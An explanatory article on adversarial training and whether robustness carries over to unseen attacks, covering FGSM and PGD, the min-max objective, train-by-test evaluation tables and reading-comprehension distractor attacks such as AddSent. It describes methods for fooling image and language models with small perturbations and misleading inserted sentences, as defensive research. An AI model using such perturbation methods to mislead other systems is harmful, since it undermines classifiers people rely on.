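# Does adversarial training transfer robustness? Comparing models trained and tested on clean and perturbed data

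## What is adversarial training, and what are clean and perturbed data?

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, a search procedure alters inputs so that the model gets them wrong, and the model then learns from the altered inputs paired with the correct answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces such tampering back to spam filters in 2004 and deep image networks in 2013. It lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient. The method builds resistance to the alterations it uses, but researchers have to test whether that resistance extends to alterations it didn't use.

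### Classifiers and altered inputs

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and returns one label from a fixed list. It has adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. A training algorithm chooses their values using a training set, a collection of examples with known correct labels. A loss function measures how badly the model does on each example, and the algorithm changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss on one small batch of examples at a time. Researchers then evaluate the finished model on a test set, which contains examples it was not trained on.

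Clean data are the original, unaltered examples. Perturbed data are the same examples after a change that should not affect the correct answer. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted each value in the picture by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon. An input altered in this way so that a model fails on it is called an adversarial example.

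For text, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms. In the film review line "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality," it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The review was just as negative as before, but the classifier's prediction flipped.

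With text, though, it is much harder to be sure that the right answer has stayed the same. Human judges in Jin and colleagues' study gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, but only 85% of the time when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In that task, changing one word can change the answer. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluded that between 96% and 99% of the texts altered by four word-substitution attacks did not keep their meaning. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since a clumsy substitute can damage a sentence's meaning and still leave the review plainly negative. But if Hauser and colleagues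 are right, part of any drop in score on perturbed text comes from giving the model bad text.

### Threat models, budgets and scores

No classifier can withstand every change to its input, because a large enough change can turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon. Researchers therefore fix in advance what the attacker may do, and call this the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. The capabilities are a set of permitted changes, usually written $S$.

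For images, $S$ usually limits the size of the perturbation. The most common limit is $\ell_\infty$, which lets every pixel value change at once, but none by more than ε. The number ε is called the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the default is 8/255, as in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, experimenters commonly allow 0.25 or 0.3. The digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after changes this large. Budgets above 0.5 are not meaningful because, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out, an attacker could then turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

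Limiting the size of a perturbation is not always the right constraint. An attacker may change a malicious program by any amount, provided it still does its harm. In tables of personal records, some fields may be off limits altogether. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) trains models to predict income and lets the attacker alter only six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours.

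Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after a stated attack, within a stated threat model, has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds, but papers use different denominators to calculate it. Rivas and Frank count only the inputs that the model labeled correctly before the attack, while Jin and colleagues divide the wrong answers by all the adversarial examples. For example, if a model has a clean accuracy of 60% and a robust accuracy of 30%, and the attack never corrects a wrong answer, then out of 100 inputs the attack causes errors on 30 of the 60 that the model had labeled correctly. The success rate is 50% by Rivas and Frank's method. It is 70% by Jin and colleagues' method, which also counts the 40 inputs that the model had mislabeled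 before the attack.

The gap between the relative drop in accuracy and the error rate on perturbed data narrows when the model is accurate on clean data. The text classifier BERT fell from 86.0% accuracy on clean film reviews to 11.5% on perturbed ones, which is a relative drop of about 87% and an error rate of 88.5%.

### Finding the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

Random noise is a poor attack because its many small effects on the model's output mostly cancel out. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a better guide because it gives the direction, brighter or darker, in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. A gradient attack uses this to change the image while keeping the model's parameters fixed, whereas ordinary training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed data.

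Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does this in a single move:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel moves up or down by the full budget $\varepsilon$. These small changes do so much damage because they add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the size of the image even though the limit per pixel stays the same. For an image with 150,000 values and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, the shift is about a thousand times the average weight. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, a network with ordinary training mislabelled 89.4% of the images that FGSM produced.

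One big step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which may be a bad guide once the image has moved. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the allowed set. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss increases. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within the budget and take seven steps of size 2, on a pixel scale where the budget is 8. The number and size of the steps also matter. Rivas and Frank train with a nominal budget of 0.3, but they note that their search takes ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input, so no field can move by more than 0.10.

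A robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The network and the perturbation budget stayed the same, and only the search for harmful perturbations improved. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the strongest attack the threat model allows.

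### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put the attack and the defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the model's loss on the input $x$ with a perturbation $\delta$ added, scored against the original label $y$. The maximum over $\delta \in S$ picks the permitted perturbation that makes this loss largest. This is the attacker's problem, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the worst-case loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which in practice means over the training set. The minimum over $\theta$ is the defender's problem of choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible. If $S$ contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to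 ordinary training.

If the value of this formula is very close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation can fool the model, whichever attack finds it. This is a far stronger property than resistance to one known attack, but it depends on solving the inner maximum, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues give experimental evidence that PGD comes close. They ran it on individual images from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better, though they grant that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

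Adversarial training can fail if the inner search for perturbations is weak. In one experiment, networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget fitted the narrow family of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD, although both attacks drew on the same set of permitted perturbations.

### One training step, and a cheaper procedure with the same name

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, puts a single step of adversarial training into one equation, which in Mądry and colleagues' notation reads:

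$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in B} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

The algorithm draws a batch $B$ of training examples. With the parameters frozen at their current values $\theta$, it runs the attack on each example $x$ to find a perturbation $\delta^*$, which gives the perturbed version $x+\delta^*$. It then computes the loss on the perturbed versions with the original labels, calculates how that loss changes with the parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The learning rate $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. After each update, the algorithm discards the perturbed inputs and attacks the updated model with the next batch, so an example gets a new perturbation each time it is reused.

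Training on adversarial examples may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem shows that it does if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues rely on their experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily. With a seven-step attack, each update also takes roughly eight times the usual computation, because the attack needs seven gradient computations before the one that updates the model.

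Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier method weighted the losses on clean and FGSM inputs equally, and also regenerated the perturbed inputs as the model changed. It cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

Many papers use the name "adversarial training" for a method that takes less computation. Jin and colleagues collected altered training texts that had fooled BERT, added them once to the original training set, and trained a new BERT from scratch on the enlarged set. Under attack, the new model's accuracy on film reviews was 18.7%, against 11.5% for the old one. There was little reason to expect more than this small gain, because the added texts were made to exploit the old BERT's weaknesses and not the new one's. Vassilev and colleagues' definition excludes this procedure because it requires examples to be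 "generated iteratively during training". Rivas and Frank mark the difference by calling their method "on-the-fly" training. Results from a fixed batch of examples are therefore poor evidence about the min-max method, and vice versa.

### What the objective leaves open

The maximum in the formula ranges only over $S$. The objective therefore covers a new attack that searches $S$ in a different way, to the extent that training came near the true maximum. For instance, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD on the standard loss. It scored 46.8% against an attack that maximised a different loss function within the same budget, almost the same as its 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The objective implies nothing about attacks that use perturbations outside $S$, such as a rotation when training used pixel noise, or a misspelling when training used synonyms.

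Tramèr and Boneh (2019) observe in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that defences built for one type of perturbation typically offer no guarantee against others and sometimes make the model more vulnerable to them. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) reports that robustness from adversarial training is mostly confined to the attacks seen in training. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Training Evaluation* describes the purpose of testing as distinguishing genuine robustness from overfitting to particular attacks, and calls for tests with attacks not used in training. To make this distinction, researchers vary the training and test data separately and report the scores in a train-by-test table, with a row for each training condition and a column for each test condition.

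This carrying-over of robustness is often called transfer, as in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which examines it with 32 attacks on a subset of the ImageNet photographs. Researchers also say that an adversarial example, or the attack, transfers when an example made on one model fools another, which often happens. An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can exploit this by training a substitute, attacking it, and trying the resulting examples on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this second kind of transfer between their two MNIST networks. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

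Transfer of robustness means that one model's robustness carries over to other kinds of perturbation, while transfer of examples means that examples made to fool one model also fool another. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 image models and found that adversarially trained models produce examples that fool other models more effectively than examples from ordinary models do. The two kinds of transfer get mixed up when experimenters make a perturbed test set against one model and reuse it on another, because the difficulty of the test then depends on how well the examples fool a model they were not made for.

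## What does each cell of the train-by-test table measure?

Every cell of a train-by-test table holds the score of one model on one test set. Experimenters usually report three configurations. In the original configuration, they test a clean-trained model on clean data. In the manipulated configuration, they test the same model on perturbed data. In the adversarially trained configuration, they train a model with perturbed data and then test it on clean data, perturbed data or both. The names "original" and "manipulated" therefore pick out single cells, while "adversarially trained" covers a whole row. A fuller table looks like this:

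| | Clean test | Matched test | Held-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | $a_{CC}$ | $a_{CM}$ | $a_{CH}$ |
| Perturbed training | $a_{PC}$ | $a_{PM}$ | $a_{PH}$ |

Here $a$ is the score, usually accuracy. The first subscript letter stands for the training data, clean (C) or perturbed (P). The second stands for the test data, which may be clean (C), perturbed in the same way as the training data (M, for matched), or perturbed by an existing attack that the experimenters held out of training (H, for held-out).

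The top left cell, $a_{CC}$, is the score that an ordinary benchmark reports. The score under attack, $a_{CM}$, reflects both the mistakes that the attack causes and those the model would make anyway. Adversarial training tries to raise $a_{PM}$, so papers often emphasize this score. A high $a_{PM}$ can mean that the model is now robust to this kind of perturbation, or that it has learned to recognize some artifact of the attack used to make its training data. The held-out column helps to separate these explanations, because a different attack may not leave the same artifact. $a_{PH}$ needs to be compared with $a_{CH}$, because 80% accuracy under a held-out attack shows no benefit from adversarial training if a clean-trained model also scores 80%.

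Papers often leave out $a_{PC}$, the score on clean data after perturbed training. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) reports it for two classifiers, one trained only on perturbed samples and the other on perturbed and unperturbed samples together, and compares both with an ordinary classifier on the same unperturbed test data. This comparison measures how the perturbed samples affect ordinary performance, but $a_{PM}$ is also needed to tell whether the retrained classifiers resist the perturbations. The term "perturbed training" covers both approaches. Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective uses only perturbed inputs, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed inputs equal weight.

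### Four differences between cells

Most of the useful information lies in the differences between cells:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{vulnerability} &= a_{CC} - a_{CM}\\
\text{matched gain} &= a_{PM} - a_{CM}\\
\text{clean cost} &= a_{CC} - a_{PC}\\
\text{transferred gain} &= a_{PH} - a_{CH}
\end{aligned}$$

Vulnerability is what the clean-trained model loses when the attack begins. Matched gain is what adversarial training adds under the attack it used, and transferred gain is what it adds under an attack it didn't use. Clean cost is what it takes away on unaltered data. A held-out attack has a vulnerability of its own, $a_{CC} - a_{CH}$. Dividing each gain by the vulnerability to the same attack gives the share of the lost score that adversarial training recovered:

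$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{a_{PM}-a_{CM}}{a_{CC}-a_{CM}} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{a_{PH}-a_{CH}}{a_{CC}-a_{CH}}$$

At 100%, the retrained model does as well under attack as the clean-trained model does without one.

Many papers instead report how much retraining shrinks the gap between a model's clean and perturbed scores. The gap is $a_{CC}-a_{CM}$ before retraining and $a_{PC}-a_{PM}$ after it. The reduction equals the matched gain plus the drop in clean score, so a model can narrow its gap by getting worse on clean data.

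Retraining on perturbed data can narrow the gap between clean and perturbed scores partly by lowering the clean score. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced passages in reading tests with edited versions from Wikipedia's revision history, then retrained six models with passages altered in the same way. For the smallest, DistilBERT, the gap shrank from 22.9 points to 11.6, but only 4.3 points of that reduction came from a higher score on the edited passages. The other 7.0 came from a lower score on the original passages. The larger RoBERTa model lost about three points on both kinds of passage, so its gap hardly changed even though retraining had made it worse.

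In a more extreme case, from *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) retrained ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, on a mixture with one perturbed example in five. Its score on perturbed questions rose from 54.0% to 66.6%, while its clean score fell from 78.2% to 62.9%. The model now did better on perturbed questions than on clean ones, so by the gap measure it had recovered more than the entire loss. By the share formula above, it had recovered 52% of the lost score.

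All of these differences are also net figures. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) compared answers to exam questions with and without about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of them. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the accuracy of Grok 4.20 without reasoning changed by only 0.1 points. But on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, accuracy fell by 21.4 points on average, even after a correction for the randomness of the model's answers. Gains on other questions cancelled out these losses. Likewise, a retrained model with the same clean accuracy as before may not get the same questions right.

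### "Manipulated" can mean the training data or the test data

In the three usual configurations, "manipulated" refers to the test data. Elsewhere it may refer to the training data, and the score then measures something else. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) reports both kinds of score in the two halves of one table. In one half, the models are trained on clean images and tested on transformed ones, which gives a score of the type $a_{CM}$. In the other half, they are trained on transformed images and tested on clean ones, which gives $a_{PC}$. In that second half, training on handwritten digits altered by one of the transformations gave an accuracy of 0.85 on clean digits, against 0.84 after clean training. A reader who mistook 0.85 for the accuracy on transformed digits would conclude without evidence that the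 transformation did no harm. No model in either half is both trained and tested on transformed images, so the table cannot show a matched gain.

Attackers can also tamper with training data to damage the finished model. A low score on clean test data then means the attack worked, whereas after adversarial training it would be a side effect of the defence. The safest label includes both the training data and the test data, as in "trained on clean data, tested on PGD examples".

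### A worked example from reading comprehension

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, filled in all six cells for a question-answering model, and the last column changed the conclusion. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. They scored models by F1, which gives partial credit for words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

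The AddSent attack adds a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph. In one example, the paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. AddSent adds: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The right answer is still John Elway, but the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

To write such a sentence, a program first changes names, numbers and other words in the question so that it asks about something else. It then picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list and combines the two into a statement. Crowd workers correct the grammar and remove sentences that contradict the real answer. Several versions usually remain, and the attack uses the one that makes the model's answer worst. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell much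 less, from 92.6 to 89.2, but Jia and Liang gave people one randomly chosen sentence per question instead of the worst of several.

Running the full attack on every training question would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang generated one raw sentence per question and skipped the crowd workers. They trained BiDAF, a reading model from 2016, from scratch on the original and perturbed questions together, and trained a second BiDAF on the original questions alone as a control. Their earlier experiments had used the parameters that BiDAF's developers released, and comparing the retrained model with those would have mixed the effect of the new data with any difference in how the two teams trained.

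They then made a slightly different attack, AddSentMod. It puts the sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and draws on another list of fake answers, so that a question about a person gets "Charles Babbage" where AddSent would offer "Jeff Dean". The F1 scores were:

| Training data | Clean test | AddSent | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Original plus AddSent questions | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

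Training on AddSent sentences lowered the score on clean data by 0.7 points, from 75.8 to 75.1. AddSent lowered the clean-trained model's score by 41.0 points, and training on AddSent sentences recovered 35.6 of them (87%). AddSentMod lowered the clean-trained model's score by 41.5 points, and the same training recovered only 4.9 (12%).

Without the last column, AddSentMod, the problem would look nearly solved, with a large gain and almost no downside. The clean-trained model scored about the same on AddSentMod (34.3) as on AddSent (34.8), so the retrained model's poor score on AddSentMod does not come from a harder test.

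Jia and Liang infer that the retrained model had learned the shortcut of ignoring the last sentence and rejecting AddSent's usual fake answers. In the perturbed training paragraphs, the last sentence was always the distractor, and ignoring it is much easier than understanding it. The inference is indirect because they changed the distractor's position and the fake answers at the same time, so their table cannot show how much the model relied on each.

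Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, reached the same suspicion without a held-out attack. They fine-tuned trained models on a few perturbed examples, then looked at the clean and matched scores together. If the gap closes and the clean score holds, they conclude that the original training data lacked variety. This happened with a test that added "and false is not true" to sentences in a reasoning task, where 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for one model. If neither score moves, the weakness probably lies in the model, as seemed true of spelling errors.

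If the clean score drops, the perturbed data probably contain some regularity that conflicts with the original data. Models trained on a set of arithmetic questions closed the whole gap but did substantially worse on the original test, and three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on the arithmetic set. Similarly, BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap on the distracting sentences after training on 400 examples, but its score on the original test dropped by 7%. Liu and colleagues attributed the drop to the distractor always coming last.

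A falling clean score is therefore a useful warning sign, but a steady one is only weak evidence that the model hasn't learned a shortcut. Jia and Liang's retrained model lost only 0.7 points on clean questions and still seems to have learned the shortcut. They had mixed the original questions into its training data, which may have taught the model to ignore the last sentence only when it looked like one of AddSent's.

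### How varied training data removed the shortcut

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested the shortcut by separating its two parts. They also built a training set in which it would not work. Their version of the attack, AddSentDiverse, puts the distracting sentence at a random place in the paragraph and takes its fake answer at random from the other SQuAD answers of the same type. Wang and Bansal trained a stronger descendant of BiDAF on three different sets. One held only the original questions, another had AddSent examples mixed in, and the last had AddSentDiverse examples mixed in, with perturbed examples making up 20% of each mixture. They tested every model on clean questions and on four attacks, one of which moved AddSent's sentence to the start of the paragraph and another of which put it in a random position:

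| Training data | Clean | AddSent (end) | Start | Random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The result for the model trained with AddSent closely matches Jia and Liang's, even though the model and the mixture are different. Training recovers 88% of the lost score on AddSent and 11% on AddSentMod. In the new columns, moving the sentence to the start, with the fake answers unchanged, lowered this model's score by 27.6 points. Changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1, so the shortcut relied far more on position than on the fake answers. The score for random placement falls between those for the start and the end, as expected, because a random place is sometimes the end.

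To check the role of position directly, Wang and Bansal trained four more models whose perturbed data differed only in where the distracting sentence stood. They tested each with the sentence at the end and at the start:

| Place in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

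Training against an adversarial sentence at one end of the paragraph helped mostly against sentences at that end. It helped somewhat at the other end, where the model with no adversarial training scored about 42, but scores for matched and unmatched positions differed by roughly 20 to 28 points. Training with random placement lowered scores by a few points on each matched test but raised them far more on the unmatched ones.

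Wang and Bansal's explanation depends on the position of the real answer. If the distractor always comes last in training, the last sentence of a perturbed paragraph never contains the answer, and a model can learn this as a rule. If the distractor can appear anywhere, the real answers are spread across the paragraph nearly as they were in the original data, so position no longer identifies the distractor. They therefore predicted that a model trained with the distractor as the third sentence would do slightly better when the test put it at the end than at the start, and that a model trained with it as the sixth sentence would do much better at the end, since a sixth sentence is often close to the last. The first model scored 75.5 with the distractor at the end and 72.8 with it at the start, and the second scored 77.7 and 64.4. These correct predictions about new models support the shortcut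 explanation better than a second low score would have.

The fake answers mattered less when the position varied in training. A model trained on varied positions scored 73.7 on AddSentMod when the fake answers in training came from a fixed list, and 77.1 when they were drawn at random.

The four nearly equal scores under attack in the bottom row of the main table are easy to over-read. Whether a column counts as held out depends on the row. AddSentMod is a held-out attack for the model trained with AddSent, but it is close to a matched test for the model trained with AddSentDiverse, whose training data included distractors at the start of paragraphs and a huge range of fake answers. All four attacks also build their sentences the same way, from an altered question and a fake answer. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that varied data removed this shortcut, but it gives little evidence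 about other types of attack, such as misspelled questions.

Another of Wang and Bansal's results helps interpret $a_{PM}$. When they also gave the model information about synonyms and antonyms, it scored 78.9 on AddSent. Of its remaining errors, 64% were on questions it also got wrong without any distractor, and a third were answers taken from the distracting sentence.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, later ran a similar check on ELECTRA-small. They trained it further on 700 random examples from a set in which about 41% of the paragraphs ended with a distracting sentence. They then made a new test by shuffling the sentences in each paragraph of that set. The model recovered 67% of the lost F1 with the distractor at the end and 28% after shuffling. Using 500 examples on which the model's answers had varied most during training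 raised these figures to 81% and 40%. Both tests used questions from the same pool as the training examples, so some of each gain may come from questions the model had already seen.

These results come from small, older models. BiDAF dates from 2016, and Wang and Bansal's model ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. The numbers should not be carried over to present-day language models, which are far larger and learn from far more varied text. Added text can still mislead recent models, though how much depends on the text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models distracting material written to resemble the question, and the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) across eleven benchmarks dropped from 77.8 to 48.0. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' meaningless words changed GPT-5.5's average on each of four benchmarks by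 no more than 0.9 points.

Training on distractors also does not always produce a matched gain. Lee and colleagues further trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples with distractors, some made by the same procedure as the question-like distractors in the test. Ordinary supervised training lowered its average score on that test from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for finding the useful information in its input raised the average to 33.4.

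### The smallest table that supports a claim of transfer

To support a claim that robustness transfers, a table needs at least two rows and three columns, like Jia and Liang's. The two scores under the held-out attack give the transferred gain, and the clean-trained model's clean score shows how much there was to recover. The matched scores are necessary because a failure to transfer is informative only if training improved robustness to the attack used in training. The remaining cell, $a_{PC}$, helps detect a model that seems robust because it has become worse at everything.

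Each row's training data must also exclude the held-out attack, which is easy to get wrong when researchers train on several attacks at once. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which trains a detector of adversarial images, distinguishes three designs. The first trains and tests the detector on the same attack. The second trains it on a mixture of all the attacks and tests it on each one separately. The paper describes this as a test of robustness to several attacks, not of generalisation to unseen ones, because the training data included them all. Only the third design tests transfer, by training on white-box attacks and testing on black-box ones, and vice versa.

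Some recent work still fills only two columns of the table, clean data and one attack. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report closing 94.9% of the gap on AddSent with ELECTRA-base, a model with 110 million parameters. Its clean score also rose, from 85.5% to 90.7%, so the improvement is not the artefact that inflated the smaller model's result. But they tested no attack other than AddSent, and they list other adversarial datasets as future work. Given what Jia and Liang found on the same attack, the model may read well, or it may have learned what AddSent's sentences look like. The clean score may also be unreliable. The paper gives the clean part of the training mixture as 10,570 SQuAD questions, the same size as SQuAD's public development set, on which it measures clean performance. If they are the same questions, the model was trained on its clean test data.

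A larger design lets every attack serve as both a matched and a held-out test. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025), which studies models that label image regions, compares a clean-trained model with four others, each trained on a different attack. The evaluation covers clean images, images perturbed by the model's own training attack, and images perturbed by all the other attacks. Testing on all the other attacks guards against choosing, by luck or on purpose, the one held-out attack that makes a method look good. This works best when each attack has a separate score, because an average could hide an attack that still succeeds.

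It also helps to add a row for a model trained directly on the held-out attack. A transferred gain of 10 points is most of what direct training achieves if that gain is 12 points, but only a quarter if it is 40. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) retrains networks on attacks that target concepts inside the network, such as the colour and shape of a road sign, and reports robustness gains competitive with those from ordinary adversarial retraining. Direct training is a useful benchmark, but transferred gains can exceed it. When Wu and colleagues retrained their reading models on synthetic changes to letters and words, the models also improved on passages with real Wikipedia edits, in some cases by more than models retrained on real edits.

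## What does testing on clean data reveal?

The accuracy on clean data of a model trained on perturbed data, $a_{PC}$, shows how much adversarial training reduces performance on ordinary inputs. The drop is large on CIFAR-10. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, labelled 94.6% of clean test photographs correctly after ordinary training and 85.2% after adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained model therefore made nearly three times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs, the only kind that many systems will ever receive.

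### Why robustness can cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarially trained models were more accurate on clean MNIST digits than ordinary ones when both had only a few training digits. As the training set grew, the advantage shrank and then reversed. The reversal isn't obvious, because perturbed images with correct labels are extra training data, and extra data usually help.

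Their explanation uses an artificial task. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn at random from a bell curve centred on $\eta y$ with a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta$ is tiny. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but with 10,000 of them and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

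An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the centre of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which cuts the accuracy of a classifier that uses their average from over 99% to under 1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 is too small to flip that feature's sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier avoids this choice. If the first feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

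$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The first feature and the weak ones point to different labels in about 5% of clean examples. A classifier that misclassifies only 1% of clean examples can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features. The attack reverses the weak features, which creates the same disagreement in the 95% of examples where the first feature was right. The classifier again follows the weak features, so it is right on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all examples.

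Tsipras and colleagues built a task in which no classifier can be both robust and very accurate, however much data it is trained on. Their argument depends on whether photographs are like this task. People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise photographs well and tiny changes don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe a closely related task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds it, but ordinary training doesn't. So a model's reliance on fragile patterns doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy.

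### How far the cost can fall

If there is a conflict, a trainer would at least like to control it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes, that a permitted perturbation can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

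$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) \;+\; \max_{X'} \,\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here the sign of $f(X)$ is the model's answer, $Y$ is the correct label (+1 or −1), and $\phi$ is a loss that falls as its argument grows. The first term is ordinary training on the clean input. The second term uses the permitted input $X'$ on which the model disagrees most with its answer to $X$, and penalises the disagreement whether or not that answer was correct. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on the second term.

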